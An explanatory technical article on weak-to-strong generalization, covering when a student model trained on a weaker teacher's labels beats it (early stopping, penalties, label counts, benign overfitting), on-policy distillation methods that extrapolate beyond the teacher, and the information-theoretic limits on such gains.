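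When exceptions made up 5% or less of the teacher's training data and were equally rare in the student's images, students were more accurate than their teachers on average in all four datasets. The gain shrank as the share of exceptions in the student's images rose towards half. This is surprising because balanced data usually helps a model ignore the background. A likely reason is that the teacher mislabels many exceptions, so adding more gives the student more wrong labels that follow a consistent pattern. When the teacher had trained on balanced data instead, adding exceptions to the student's images increased the gain.

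Liu, Dong and Lei also give a theory for numerical answers. Let ℓ, *u* and *t* be the shares of exceptions in the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited labels, their average errors are proportional to

teacher: *p* + (*t* − ℓ)²*M*

student: 1 + (*u* − ℓ)²*M*

Here *M* measures how sharply the exceptions differ from the other inputs, and *p*, which is at least 2, measures how much the teacher's features mix the background with the object. If *u* equals ℓ, the student always has the lower error. But suppose exceptions make up half the test inputs, 40% of the teacher's training data and 10% of the student's. The teacher's error is then *p* + 0.01*M* and the student's is 1 + 0.09*M*. With *p* = 2, the student does worse than the teacher whenever *M* is above 12.5, however many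 labels the student gets.

Training the student again on the inputs where it was most confident, with a loss that penalizes it less for confidently rejecting a label, partly repaired the damage. This raised average accuracy above the ordinary student's in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher was the biased one, the confident inputs contained fewer exceptions, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's.

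The teacher's labels alone do not reveal such regions, but a developer with a few hundred known answers can look for them before training. The developer takes the inputs that the teacher gets wrong, makes several variations of each that leave the correct answer unchanged, and has the teacher label them. If most of those labels are correct, a student that treats the variations alike has a good chance of correcting the original mistake. If most are wrong, it will probably learn the mistake. After training, the developer can run the student on the same variations to check whether it treats them alike. If its answers often change from one variation to another, correct labels on similar inputs will do little to correct its mistakes.

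## How features, regularisation and the number of labels decide the outcome

A student learns some patterns in its labels much faster than others. If the patterns it would learn late are mostly the teacher's errors, it can become more accurate than the teacher by not learning them.

Suppose a teacher estimates house prices by adding up 100 terms. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by a direction, which is a pattern in the inputs such as floor area. If the directions are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the teacher's mean squared error is the sum, over all 100 directions, of the squared difference between the teacher's coefficient and the correct one.

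Now suppose the true price depends on only 10 of the 100 directions, while the teacher's error of 1.0 is spread evenly over all of them, at 0.01 each. The correct coefficients in the other 90 directions are zero, so the teacher's coefficients there are pure error. A student that copies the teacher's coefficients in the 10 useful directions and sets the rest to zero has an error of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while one that copies all 100 has the same error as the teacher, 1.0.

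The labels don't show which 10 directions to keep, but the speed of learning can do the selecting. Take a linear student that starts with every coefficient at zero and trains in small steps on plenty of labels. After training time *t*,

student's coefficient = (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) × teacher's coefficient

where λ measures how strongly the student's features vary along that direction. Suppose λ is 1 for the 10 useful directions and 0.01 for the others, each useful direction has a true coefficient of 1, and the teacher's errors are unrelated to the truth. The student's error then changes as follows:

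| Training time | Error in the 10 useful directions | Error in the other 90 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

At time 1 the student is worse than the teacher because it has not yet learned enough of the truth. By time 500 it has also learned nearly all of the teacher's errors. Stopping early filters out these errors only if the truth lies mostly in directions the student learns quickly and the teacher's error mostly in directions it learns slowly. If the whole error of 1.0 lay in the 10 useful directions, stopping early would remove almost none of it.

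### Early stopping and its limit

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, proved that early stopping can be enough for a student to exceed its teacher, even without pretraining. They studied random feature networks, which are two-layer networks where the first layer's weights are random and fixed and only the second layer's are trained. The teacher learns from unlimited correct labels, and its only handicap is having few units. Because its random features do not line up with the useful directions, its approximation of the truth also has nonzero coefficients in directions where the correct coefficient is zero. The student is wide enough to represent every direction separately, and it trains on unlimited teacher labels and stops early.

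They scale errors so that always answering zero gives an error of 1, which allows comparison across problems. With linear units, the student's error is at most on the order of the teacher's error squared, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a teacher error of 0.1 could become a student error of roughly 0.01. For ReLU units, the common kind that output zero for negative inputs, they proved an exponent of about 1.5 instead of 2, assuming the features behave like Gaussian variables. In simulations with a student of 16,384 units and teachers of 16 to 256, the exponent was 1.85. When training continued to the end, the student's error returned to the teacher's. Under a similar assumption, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* obtains an exponent of 2 for ReLU units when the truth consists of a single kind of pattern.

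Medvedev and colleagues prove that the error of a student of this kind is always at least three quarters of the teacher's error squared, and their exact formula is slightly stricter. The lowest possible student error is 0.65 for a teacher error of 0.9, 0.19 for a teacher error of 0.5, and 0.009 for a teacher error of 0.1.

They also prove a weaker limit that is easier to follow. If a teacher has an error of 0.9 and scaling its answers down would not help, the mean square of its answers is at most 0.1. Their root mean square is then at most √0.1, or about 0.32, while that of the truth is 1. A student that starts from zero and fits these answers does not produce larger ones, so its error is at least (1 − √0.1)², or about 0.47. The same limit applies to a chain of students, each trained on the one before, because the answers never grow from one student to the next.

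The limit also holds for students with excellent pretrained features if their last layer starts from zero. A student that starts from a pretrained last layer already makes its own predictions, so the limit does not apply to it.

These results assume training on the average over all inputs. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear student that instead takes one step per label, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The student inherits all of the teacher's noise in the directions it has learned, but only a small fraction in the rest. It can therefore avoid more noise when the task needs fewer directions. In the paper's simulations, early stopping mattered most for tasks that need few directions.

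### Penalties on large weights

Penalising large weights can have some of the same effects as early stopping. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which pulls the student's answers towards zero. Moniri and Hassani analysed a case in which all directions are equally strong. The penalty then shrinks useful and useless directions equally, but this may still help.

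One of their settings has 500 features, 2,000 labels for the teacher and a noise variance of 1, with the truth scaled to a mean square of 1. By their formulas, a teacher trained without a penalty has an error of about 0.33. If its student has unlimited labels and a penalty λ, the student multiplies every teacher coefficient by *s* = 1/(1 + λ), so

student's error = (1 − *s*)² + 0.33*s*²

The first term is the error from shrinking the truth, and the second is the error from the noise that remains. The total error is lowest, at 0.25, when *s* = 0.75. The student beats the teacher for any penalty between 0 and 1. A larger penalty adds more error by shrinking the truth than it removes by shrinking the noise.

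This gain comes from correcting for a teacher penalty that was too small. The best penalty for the teacher is the noise variance times the number of features divided by the number of labels, which is 0.25 here. A teacher trained with that penalty has an error of about 0.24, and no student in this setting can beat it. A student also cannot beat a teacher whose penalty is too large. When the student has fewer labels than features, it loses some of the teacher's information, so only a middle range of student penalties can improve on the teacher, and for some teachers no penalty does.

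A student can beat even a well-tuned teacher if its penalty suits the task better. Moniri and Hassani gave the student a lighter penalty along one direction, as though pretraining had found that direction useful. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation between this direction and the truth. In their simulations, students with a low correlation never beat the best-tuned teacher, but students with a high correlation did at some penalty strengths.

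### Fitting every label exactly

Some students can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new inputs, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, used it to construct an extreme case for questions with two possible answers. As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, the level of random guessing, while the student's approaches 100%.

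The student has many more features than labels and fits all the labels with the smallest possible weights. A few of its features are strong, and one of them determines the correct answer. The teacher's answers are slightly correlated with that feature, so the feature's effect adds up over many labels. The student fits the errors mostly with a huge number of weak features, each of which has little effect on new answers. Nakkiran and Bansal's network, by contrast, fitted its wrong labels exactly and repeated the errors on new photographs.

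The number of teacher labels has to be in the right range for the student to succeed. Let *n* be the number of correct labels the teacher trained on. In one case that Wu and Sahai simulated, the student has about *n*² features, and their theorem guarantees success when the number of teacher labels grows faster than *n* but more slowly than *n*^1.2. In another case, where the student has fewer features and its strong ones stand out less, they predict failure. The simulations used *n* = 50 and agreed with both predictions, though accuracy rose gradually rather than in the sudden jump the theorem describes for very large problems.

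The result also depends on the student having better features than the teacher. Both models have the feature that determines the answer, but in the student it is stronger relative to the other features. If the features had the same strengths in both models, a student trained by a teacher that guesses would also guess.

This is compatible with the limit from Medvedev and colleagues, which implies that a nearly useless teacher produces a nearly useless student, because Medvedev and colleagues measure squared error while Wu and Sahai count correct answers. Suppose the truth is always +1 or −1, and a student answers +0.1 or −0.1 with the correct sign every time. Its squared error is 0.81, not much better than always answering zero, but its accuracy is 100%.

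### When the student's error falls faster

A student can also improve more from additional correct labels than the teacher does, even though only the teacher is trained on them. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* compares how fast the student's and teacher's errors fall as the teacher's training set grows.

Suppose a teacher fits *k* directions to *n* noisy labels. Ignoring constants, noise adds about *k*/*n* to its error, and the part of the truth it leaves out adds an amount that shrinks as *k* grows, say 1/*k*². With a million labels, the best *k* is about 100. At *k* = 100, each source adds 0.0001, for a total error of 0.0002. If the teacher always uses the best *k* for its number of labels, its error falls 100-fold each time *n* grows 1,000-fold.

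A teacher with too many features and too small a penalty might instead always fit half as many directions as it has labels. Its noise error then stays near 0.5 however many labels it gets. A student that keeps only the 100 strongest directions picks up only the noise in those directions, so its error is again about 0.0002. Its error falls at the best possible rate even though the teacher does not improve. The student needs roughly as many labels from the teacher as the teacher has directions, here 500,000, to achieve this.

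The same paper proves that no student improves on the rate of a teacher that already uses the best width and penalty. When the teacher's error comes mainly from noise, a suitable student can always improve the rate. When it comes mainly from having too few features, a student can sometimes improve the rate even if all the teacher's labels were correct, provided the true function is smooth enough.

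The best width for the student depends on whether the teacher's problem is too few features or noise. To correct for too few features, the student has to be wider than the teacher. To remove noise when it has unlimited labels, the student has to be narrower, because then only its width limits what it copies. In both cases, it must effectively fit fewer directions than the teacher.

The formulas behind these rates closely predicted students' errors on MNIST's handwritten digits. Those tests used random feature models, so they support the calculations but do not show that other networks behave the same way.

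### Too few labels and too many

A student may need no penalty or early stopping if it has a limited number of labels. For example, the linear student described earlier from *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the smallest weights that fit its labels. It copies the teacher exactly when it has at least as many labels as features, but with fewer labels it keeps more of the strong directions than of the weak ones.

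In one simulation, the teacher and student each had 400 features, and the teacher had trained on 200 noisy ground-truth labels. The student began to beat the teacher when trained on about 17 of the teacher's labels. Its advantage grew, then shrank as the number of labels approached 400, and would be zero at 400 or more. When the strength of the directions fell off more steeply, the student needed about 38 labels to beat the teacher. If all directions are equally strong, limiting the number of labels cannot separate truth from error, because the student keeps the same share of both.

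With a noisier teacher, there can be two separate ranges of label counts in which the student beats the teacher. With the steeper fall-off and four times the noise, the student beat the teacher with one or two labels, did worse with between about 3 and 29, and beat it again with more. A student trained on two labels makes only weak predictions, but these can be more accurate than a very noisy teacher's.

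When the student has a limited number of random features as well as a limited number of labels, whichever is smaller controls how much of the teacher it copies. In one of the paper's examples the inputs have 400 dimensions, of which 20 carry the truth. The teacher has 16 features and the student has 320. The paper's formulas, which describe the limit of large problems, give these ranges:

| Number of teacher labels | Student compared with its teacher |
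|---|---|
| Fewer than about 45 | Worse |
| About 45 to 143 | Better |
| About 143 to 649 | Worse |
| More than about 649 | Better |

Below 320 labels, the number of labels limits the student. Adding labels first helps it learn the truth, then makes it learn the teacher's errors. Around 320, where the number of labels equals the number of features, the student's weights become unstable and its error rises sharply. Beyond 320, the number of features limits the student, so more labels only make the fit more stable, and the student eventually becomes more accurate than its teacher again. If it also had 400 or more features, neither limit would apply and it would copy the teacher exactly. The simulated results followed the formulas closely except near 320 labels.

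This student does worse with 300 labels than with 100, but adding labels does harm only up to a certain number. The formulas also show that, in this model, a student can gain only if it has more features than its teacher and if its width and number of labels are each at least the number of dimensions that carry the true signal.

### What the teacher never learned

Filtering cannot supply what the teacher left out, although it can remove what the teacher wrongly added. Suppose the house price also depends on an 11th direction, which contributes 0.5 to the mean square of the price, and the teacher's coefficient for it is zero. The teacher's error is now 1.5. By the earlier formula, the student's coefficient for this direction is (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) × 0 = 0, whatever the training time. Stopping at the best time reduces the student's error to about 0.6, but no stopping time can reduce it below 0.5.

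*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* proves a version of this for wide networks. The true function is mostly a simple pattern, plus a small amount of a more complex one. The teacher has enough units to learn the simple pattern but not the complex one. As the number of inputs *d* grows, the complex part shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*, and so does the teacher's error. The student's error falls no faster than 1/*d*, no matter when training stops, so the student can improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor. A low teacher error therefore does not guarantee that a large improvement is possible, because the remaining error may come from a pattern the teacher never learned.

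Even when the teacher has learned both patterns, there can be no ideal time to stop training the student. The student learns the complex pattern slowly, and by the time it has, it has also copied some of the teacher's errors. In the paper's example, the teacher's error falls as 1/*d*³ and the best student's as 1/*d*⁵. This is a large improvement, but squaring the teacher's error would give 1/*d*⁶.

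Wu and colleagues calculate how much a student's error increases when it learns from a teacher's labels instead of ground truth. With unlimited labels in both cases, the student's mean squared error increases by the mean square of the part of the truth that the student can represent and the teacher cannot.

A student that already knows the missing part is in a different position. If a linear student starts with its own coefficients instead of zeros, the earlier formula becomes

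student's coefficient = e^(−λ*t*) × its own starting coefficient + (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) × teacher's coefficient

In a direction where the teacher has learned nothing, the student keeps a fraction e^(−λ*t*) of what it had already learned, where λ is the strength of the direction and *t* is the training time. With λ = 0.01, it keeps 95% at time 5 but less than 1% at time 500. With λ = 1, it keeps less than 1% by time 5. Training on the teacher's labels can therefore erase what the student had learned and the teacher had not, and it does so faster in stronger directions.

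Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism is a nonlinear version of this. The student keeps the hard part of a task from pretraining and learns the easy part from the teacher. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, where reasoning is the hard part and vocabulary is the easy part. They prove that after one training step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights align with both skills, but they do not calculate how much its error falls. They also warn that training for too long could make the student forget the hard part.

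### Choosing width, labels, penalty and stopping time

All four settings control how much of the teacher's function the student takes in, and each can be wrong in either direction:

| Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | The student is wrong on many inputs the teacher gets right | Agreement with the teacher on new inputs keeps rising while accuracy on known answers falls |
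| Penalty | The student repeats the teacher's errors on new inputs | Numerical answers bunch together near zero, and the student does worse even where the teacher is right |
| Number of labels | Students trained on different samples of labels give different answers | With no other limit on training, the student's answers become almost identical to the teacher's |
| Student width | The student makes large errors even when trained on ground truth | With plenty of labels and no other limit, the student copies the teacher |

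If the student's error peaks at one label count, that count is probably close to the number of features. Adding labels, changing the student's width or adding a regularisation penalty should reduce the error.

Limiting the student in one way is often enough to keep it from copying the teacher's errors. A student with few labels, a heavy penalty and a short training run may also fail to learn what the teacher gets right. The simplest approach is usually to generate plenty of labels, use a student wide enough to do well on ground truth, and limit it through the penalty or stopping time, which are easier to adjust. A developer can save copies of the student during training and score each on a few hundred examples with known correct answers. Held-out teacher labels would instead measure agreement with the teacher, so they tend to favour the last copy even if an earlier one was more accurate.

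Before adjusting the student, it helps to check the teacher. If several versions of the teacher, trained on different samples of correct labels, give noticeably different answers, much of the teacher's error is noise that a student might filter out. If they all make the same errors, the teacher may lack features or have too heavy a penalty, and a heavier penalty on the student is unlikely to help. Retraining the teacher with a better penalty may work as well as training a student, as in the example with errors of 0.25 and 0.24.

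### How far this applies to large language models

Most of these results are for models whose features stay fixed during training and whose numerical predictions are scored by squared error. The usual argument for applying them to larger networks is that fine-tuning may barely change the network's weights, in which case it behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. Wu and Sahai rely on this argument, as do Wu and colleagues. It does not cover fine-tuning that changes the features, and Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues obtained much larger gains by updating the features than by training only the last layer.

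A pretrained language model also has a different starting point, because it gives answers before it sees any of the teacher's labels. The limit set by the square of the teacher's error therefore does not apply. The student might do much better than that limit if its prior knowledge is good, or worse than a student that started from zero if its initial answers are confidently wrong.

Nobody knows in advance which directions in a model's features predict the correct labels for a language task, or how strong those directions are. Wu and colleagues estimated this for pretrained image models by training a linear classifier on a growing number of each model's strongest directions. The models that did better on the task reached 90% of their full performance with fewer directions. When an older network, AlexNet, was the teacher, these models also recovered more of the performance gap, meaning that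 their gain over the teacher was a larger share of the gain they would have got from training on ground truth. This fits the theory, though better models differ in many other ways, and here too only the last layer was trained.

The closest evidence for language models comes from distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, cited in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher. This matches the decline at high label counts in the linear models, but the experiments do not establish that spectral filtering causes the decline in language models.

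## Extrapolating from what training changed in the teacher

In the accounts so far, the student is trained to match the teacher's answers and improves on the teacher where it fails to copy them. Several methods from 2026 instead train the student to go beyond the teacher. They compare the teacher with the version from before its last round of training, then push the student further in the same direction than the teacher moved. If that training raised the teacher's chance of a right answer from 40% to 60%, the student's target is above 60%.

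Comparing the teacher with the earlier model provides information that the teacher's answers alone do not contain. If the teacher gives an answer 60% of the time, that frequency may have risen or fallen during training, and only the earlier model's answers show which.

### Scoring the student's own answers

These methods start from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token (a word or piece of a word). *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares this to a chess coach who grades every move a novice makes. A novice who only watches a grandmaster sees strong moves in positions that novices rarely reach, and a novice who plays without a coach learns only who won.

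Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give a token. The token's score is log(*q*/*p*). If the student gives it 20% and the teacher 40%, the score is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. The average score over the student's own answers is −KL(*p*, *q*), the negative of the reversed loss discussed earlier. This average is highest when the two models match, so on-policy distillation by itself is another form of imitation.

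### From imitation to extrapolation

Let *b* be the probability that the earlier model gives. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract log *b* in the score:

log(*q*/*p*) = log(*q*/*b*) − log(*p*/*b*)

The first term on the right rewards whatever the teacher's training made more likely. The second, averaged over the student's answers, is KL(*p*, *b*), a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Imitation gives the two equal weight. Multiplying the reward by a factor λ gives

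λ log(*q*/*b*) − log(*p*/*b*) = log[*b* × (*q*/*b*)^λ] − log *p*

This has the same form as the original score, with *b* × (*q*/*b*)^λ in the teacher's place. These values do not generally add up to one, but dividing them by their total, *Z*, changes the score only by a constant. The student therefore does best by matching

target = *b* × (*q*/*b*)^λ ÷ *Z*

The target is the earlier model at λ = 0, the teacher at λ = 1, and an extrapolation beyond the teacher when λ > 1.

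Suppose a question has two possible answers, and training raised the right one from 40% to 60%. At λ = 2, the right answer gets 0.4 × 1.5² = 0.9 and the wrong one gets 0.6 × (2/3)² = 0.267. Dividing by the total of 1.167 gives the right answer 77%. If training lowered the right answer from 40% to 30%, the same calculation gives 22%. The table adds two cases in which the teacher's most common answer is a poor guide to the result:

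| Right answer before the teacher's training | After it (λ = 1) | Target at λ = 1.25 | Target at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 77% |
| 40% | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| 10% | 30% | 38% | 62% |
| 70% | 60% | 57% | 49% |

In the third row, the teacher is usually wrong, so neither a vote nor low-temperature sampling would find the right answer, but extrapolation makes it the most probable one. In the last row, the teacher is usually right, but extrapolation makes a wrong answer the most probable. The effect of extrapolation depends on whether training moved the teacher towards the truth on that question.

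In theory, the difference between the teacher and the earlier model reflects the reward used in training. Suppose the teacher was trained to maximise a reward *r* minus β times the KL divergence from the earlier model, *b*. The best possible teacher is then *q* = *b* × e^(*r*/β) ÷ *Z*, so log(*q*/*b*) equals *r*/β plus a constant. Setting λ = 2 doubles this log ratio, which has the same effect as halving the penalty β in the teacher's training. If the reward favours wrong answers, extrapolation favours them more strongly too. The argument applies only loosely to the experiments by Yang and colleagues, who trained their teachers without this penalty.

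### Going past a teacher of the same size

Yang and colleagues call training with λ above 1 reward extrapolation, or ExOPD. Their student was Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, and the teachers were copies of it after reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. One copy trained on mathematics and the other on programming. A program gave the reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed every test. The student then trained for 50 steps on its teacher's scores, without seeing the program's verdicts:

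| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

In mathematics, imitation accounts for 31.1 of the 32.6 points the student gained, and extrapolation for the other 1.5. Yang and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 after trying several values on the same benchmarks, which may slightly inflate the result. A single student that learned from both teachers also beat each teacher in that teacher's field, scoring 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in programming.

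Part of this gain may be improvement that the teacher would have made with more training. A further 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9, but a teacher trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500 reached 51.9, well above the extrapolating student. A new student that extrapolated from this stronger teacher scored 52.2, so the student's advantage in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3. In programming the advantage persisted, with the student scoring 64.3 and the teacher 63.1.

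Extrapolation can also improve a student even when the student still scores below its teacher. With a much larger teacher that scored 59.7 in mathematics, the 4B student reached 42.6 by imitation and 45.3 by extrapolation.

### Adding a small model's improvement to a larger one

The starting point does not have to be the teacher's earlier version. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, apply a small model's change to a larger student. Their method, W2S-OPD, uses

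target = student's starting model × (small model after ÷ small model before)^α ÷ *Z*

where α plays the role of λ. If training took the small model from 40% to 60%, it multiplied the odds of the right answer by 2.25. A larger student that starts at 50% then has a target of 69% at α = 1, which already exceeds the teacher.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps, using versions of a 4B model from before and after reinforcement learning. The student's mathematics score rose from 17.0 to 51.8, above both the trained 4B model (48.8) and a student that imitated that model (46.5). Its programming score rose from 57.6 to 60.9 but stayed below the trained 4B model's 61.5. The trained 4B model apparently came from Yang and colleagues, who had measured it at 46.0 on the same four mathematics competitions. Given this 2.8-point difference, scores are probably better compared within a paper than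 between papers.

The two small models can also differ in size instead of training. When Yu and colleagues used the released 4B and 0.6B models without further training, the 8B student's mathematics score rose from 17.0 to 23.0, although the two small models scored only 14.9 and 1.7. Replacing the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one reduced the student's score to 21.7, perhaps because the smaller difference in ability gave a weaker signal. In another version, they gave one 4B model a correct hint and then a wrong one, and used the difference between its two sets of probabilities. This raised the student's score only to 18.4, and writing the hints requires known solutions.

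### Amplifying a checker's signal

On-Policy Reverse Distillation, or OPRD, instead uses the teacher's change to rescale part of the student's update (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*). A program checks each of the student's answers, and OPRD calculates the update that would make correct answers more likely. It then splits this update into a part along the direction of the teacher's change and a part at right angles to it, and multiplies only the first part by 1 + λ.

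Suppose the update based on the checker's results is 3 units along the teacher's direction and 4 units at right angles to it. With the default λ of 0.5, OPRD increases the first component to 4.5 and leaves the second at 4. If the first component is instead 3 units against the teacher's direction, OPRD increases it to 4.5 units against, though it phases in this second kind of amplification gradually. Here λ scales part of the update rather than serving as an exponent, and there is no target beyond the teacher. The checker determines what counts as an improvement, and the teacher's change affects how quickly the student makes it.

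With 4B teachers and 8B students, OPRD averaged 51.9 in mathematics, compared with 38.7 for the teacher, 39.4 for training with the checker alone and 44.0 for a method that combined the checker with imitation. The students' scores are averages over five points during training, so they depend on how fast the students learned as well as on their final results. OPRD reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than training with the checker alone.

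### Separating the teacher's direction from the checker

Park and colleagues also compared methods on a mathematics competition, logic puzzles and string manipulation. One of these methods, Direct-OPD from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), directly rewards a larger student for following the change that training made in the small model.

| What guided the student's training | Average score |
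|---|---|
| Nothing (student before training) | 13.2 |
| Teacher's final probabilities (imitation) | 45.7 |
| Teacher's change, with Direct-OPD | 37.8 |
| Teacher's change, with W2S-OPD | 49.2 |
| Checker | 45.4 |
| Checker and teacher's change, with OPRD | 60.8 |

The teacher scored 44.0. W2S-OPD beat that score by 5.2 points without a checker in the student's training, training with the checker alone beat it by 1.4, and OPRD beat it by 16.8. The teacher's change is useful by itself, but the largest gain also needed the checker. Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD train toward targets of the same mathematical form, so the 11-point gap between them probably comes from their settings. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which may not suit these tasks.

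In one OPRD experiment, a teacher that solved only 29% of the logic puzzles helped its student reach about 88%. The checker supplied the standard of correctness, so this result does not show that the student could learn to exceed the teacher from the teacher's answers alone.

A checker also contributed indirectly to ExOPD and to W2S-OPD's main result, because the teachers had trained with one. *RISE* (2026) tests removing the checker-based phase from a related method that extrapolates a model's own changes over repeated rounds. Without that phase, the model eventually produced text that never ended. The untrained 4B and 0.6B pair is the clearest case of a gain with no checker added, but that gain was much smaller.

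### How far to extrapolate

The exponent λ most affects tokens whose probability changed by a large factor, even if they remain rare. Suppose training raised the right token from 50% to 60% and a useless one from 0.001% to 0.1%, while a common wrong token fell from about 50% to 39.9%. The useless token's target probability is then 0.3% at λ = 1.25, 9% at λ = 2 and 90% at λ = 3. In *REOPD*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that using one λ for every token steers training toward tokens with such extreme ratios, and report that the best λ differs between subjects.

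*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) limits how far the target may move from the teacher at each token, measured by KL divergence. With the usual limit of 1, a token to which the teacher gives 0.1% probability can get at most about 25% in the target. In one setting, removing the limit cut the student's score from 47.2 to 43.3, and removing extrapolation cut it to 34.2. In another, the teacher's earlier version was unavailable, so the student's starting model took its place. ExOPD scored 33.8 there, compared with 38.9 for plain imitation and 46.3 for the full D²-OPD method. These are single training runs, and every student stayed far below its teacher's score of about 78.

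Extrapolation can also amplify the teacher's mistakes. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to end lists one item early in about 19% of its answers. A student that already made this mistake 1.3% of the time made it 19.8% of the time after training at λ = 1, and 48.1% at λ = 1.4, close to the 43% given by the target formula. Students that almost never made the mistake usually did not pick it up within 42 training steps at either setting, because the teacher scores only what the student writes. The same may be true of correct answers that the student almost never writes, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

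The direction includes everything that training changed, such as the length of answers. On one puzzle task, Park and colleagues' teacher learned early in training to write much shorter answers. The OPRD student copied this and stalled at 52.5%. When the researchers instead measured the teacher's change from a later point, after most of the shortening, the student reached 89.5%.

Extrapolation tends to make answers longer. Yang and colleagues found that answers grew longer as λ rose, and that at λ = 1.5 training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Li and colleagues found that a larger λ lowered mathematics scores with a 16,000-token limit on answers but raised them with a 32,000-token limit, so the limit can determine whether extrapolation seems to help. Accuracy can also rise while answers get worse in other ways. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes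 a student whose accuracy rose by 5.2 points while 99.4% of its answers reached the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition.

Before training a student, a developer can check the direction by comparing how often the earlier and later teachers correctly answer each of a few hundred questions with known answers. Extrapolation is likely to reduce accuracy on questions where the later teacher does worse. The target only combines the probabilities of existing models, so the developer can also generate answers directly from it at several values of λ and score them. During training, answers that keep getting longer, hit the length limit more often or repeat themselves are signs that λ is too high, even if accuracy is still rising.

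## What the teacher's labels alone cannot supply

Extrapolation needs the teacher's earlier version because the teacher's answers don't show which way training moved them. According to a common argument, every real gain over a teacher needs outside information like this. On this view, the student learns about the truth only through the teacher's labels, and a calculation on those labels cannot reveal a fact they don't contain. If the teacher labels Sydney as the capital of Australia, a student that has never encountered Canberra won't learn the correct answer however long it trains.

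The training objective rewards the student only for matching the teacher, so it gives no reason to expect the student to do better than the teacher. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that if a student moves towards the truth instead, something besides imitation caused the change, and any account of how the student learned should include that cause.

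The theorem behind the argument is the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, written I(*A*; *B*), which is the average number of bits that learning *B* tells you about *A*. Let *Y* be the truth, *T* the teacher's labels and *S* the trained student. Then

I(*Y*; *S*) ≤ I(*Y*; *T*)

provided that the student has no connection to the truth except through the labels. In symbols the condition is I(*Y*; *S* | *T*) = 0, meaning that someone who already had the labels would learn nothing more about the truth by examining the student. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which splits the information in the labels and the student together in two ways:

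I(*Y*; *T*, *S*) = I(*Y*; *T*) + I(*Y*; *S* | *T*) = I(*Y*; *S*) + I(*Y*; *T* | *S*)

The condition makes I(*Y*; *S* | *T*) zero, so I(*Y*; *S*) equals I(*Y*; *T*) minus I(*Y*; *T* | *S*). The subtracted term cannot be negative, so I(*Y*; *S*) cannot exceed I(*Y*; *T*). Randomness in training, such as the order of the examples, does not change this because it is unrelated to the truth.

### Information is not accuracy

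The inequality limits how much information a student can have about the correct answers, but not how often it is right. As an example, three teachers answer yes-or-no questions. For the first two, half of the correct answers are yes.

| Teacher | Accuracy | Information in each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, with random errors | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| Always gives the wrong answer | 0% | 1 bit |
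| Always says no, where 90% of the correct answers are no | 90% | 0 bits |

Reversing the labels of the teacher that is always wrong would give every correct answer, but someone has to know to reverse them. A student trained on them in the ordinary way scores 0%. The teacher that always answers no scores highest of the three, even though its labels give no information about which answers are correct.

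Each answer from the 60% teacher carries little information, but the information adds up. If the teacher answers one question 101 times, the answers together carry about 0.92 bits of the one bit needed, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. A student that learned the majority answer would have no more information than the 101 labels contain, as the inequality requires, but it would be far more accurate than the teacher is on any single attempt.

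The same reasoning applies when the student sees each question only once, as long as one rule connects the answers. Picking the correct rule out of a million candidates takes about 20 bits. At 0.03 bits per label, no method could reliably do it with fewer than about 690 labels. But 10,000 labels can carry up to 290 bits, far more than the 20 needed, even though 4,000 of the labels are wrong.

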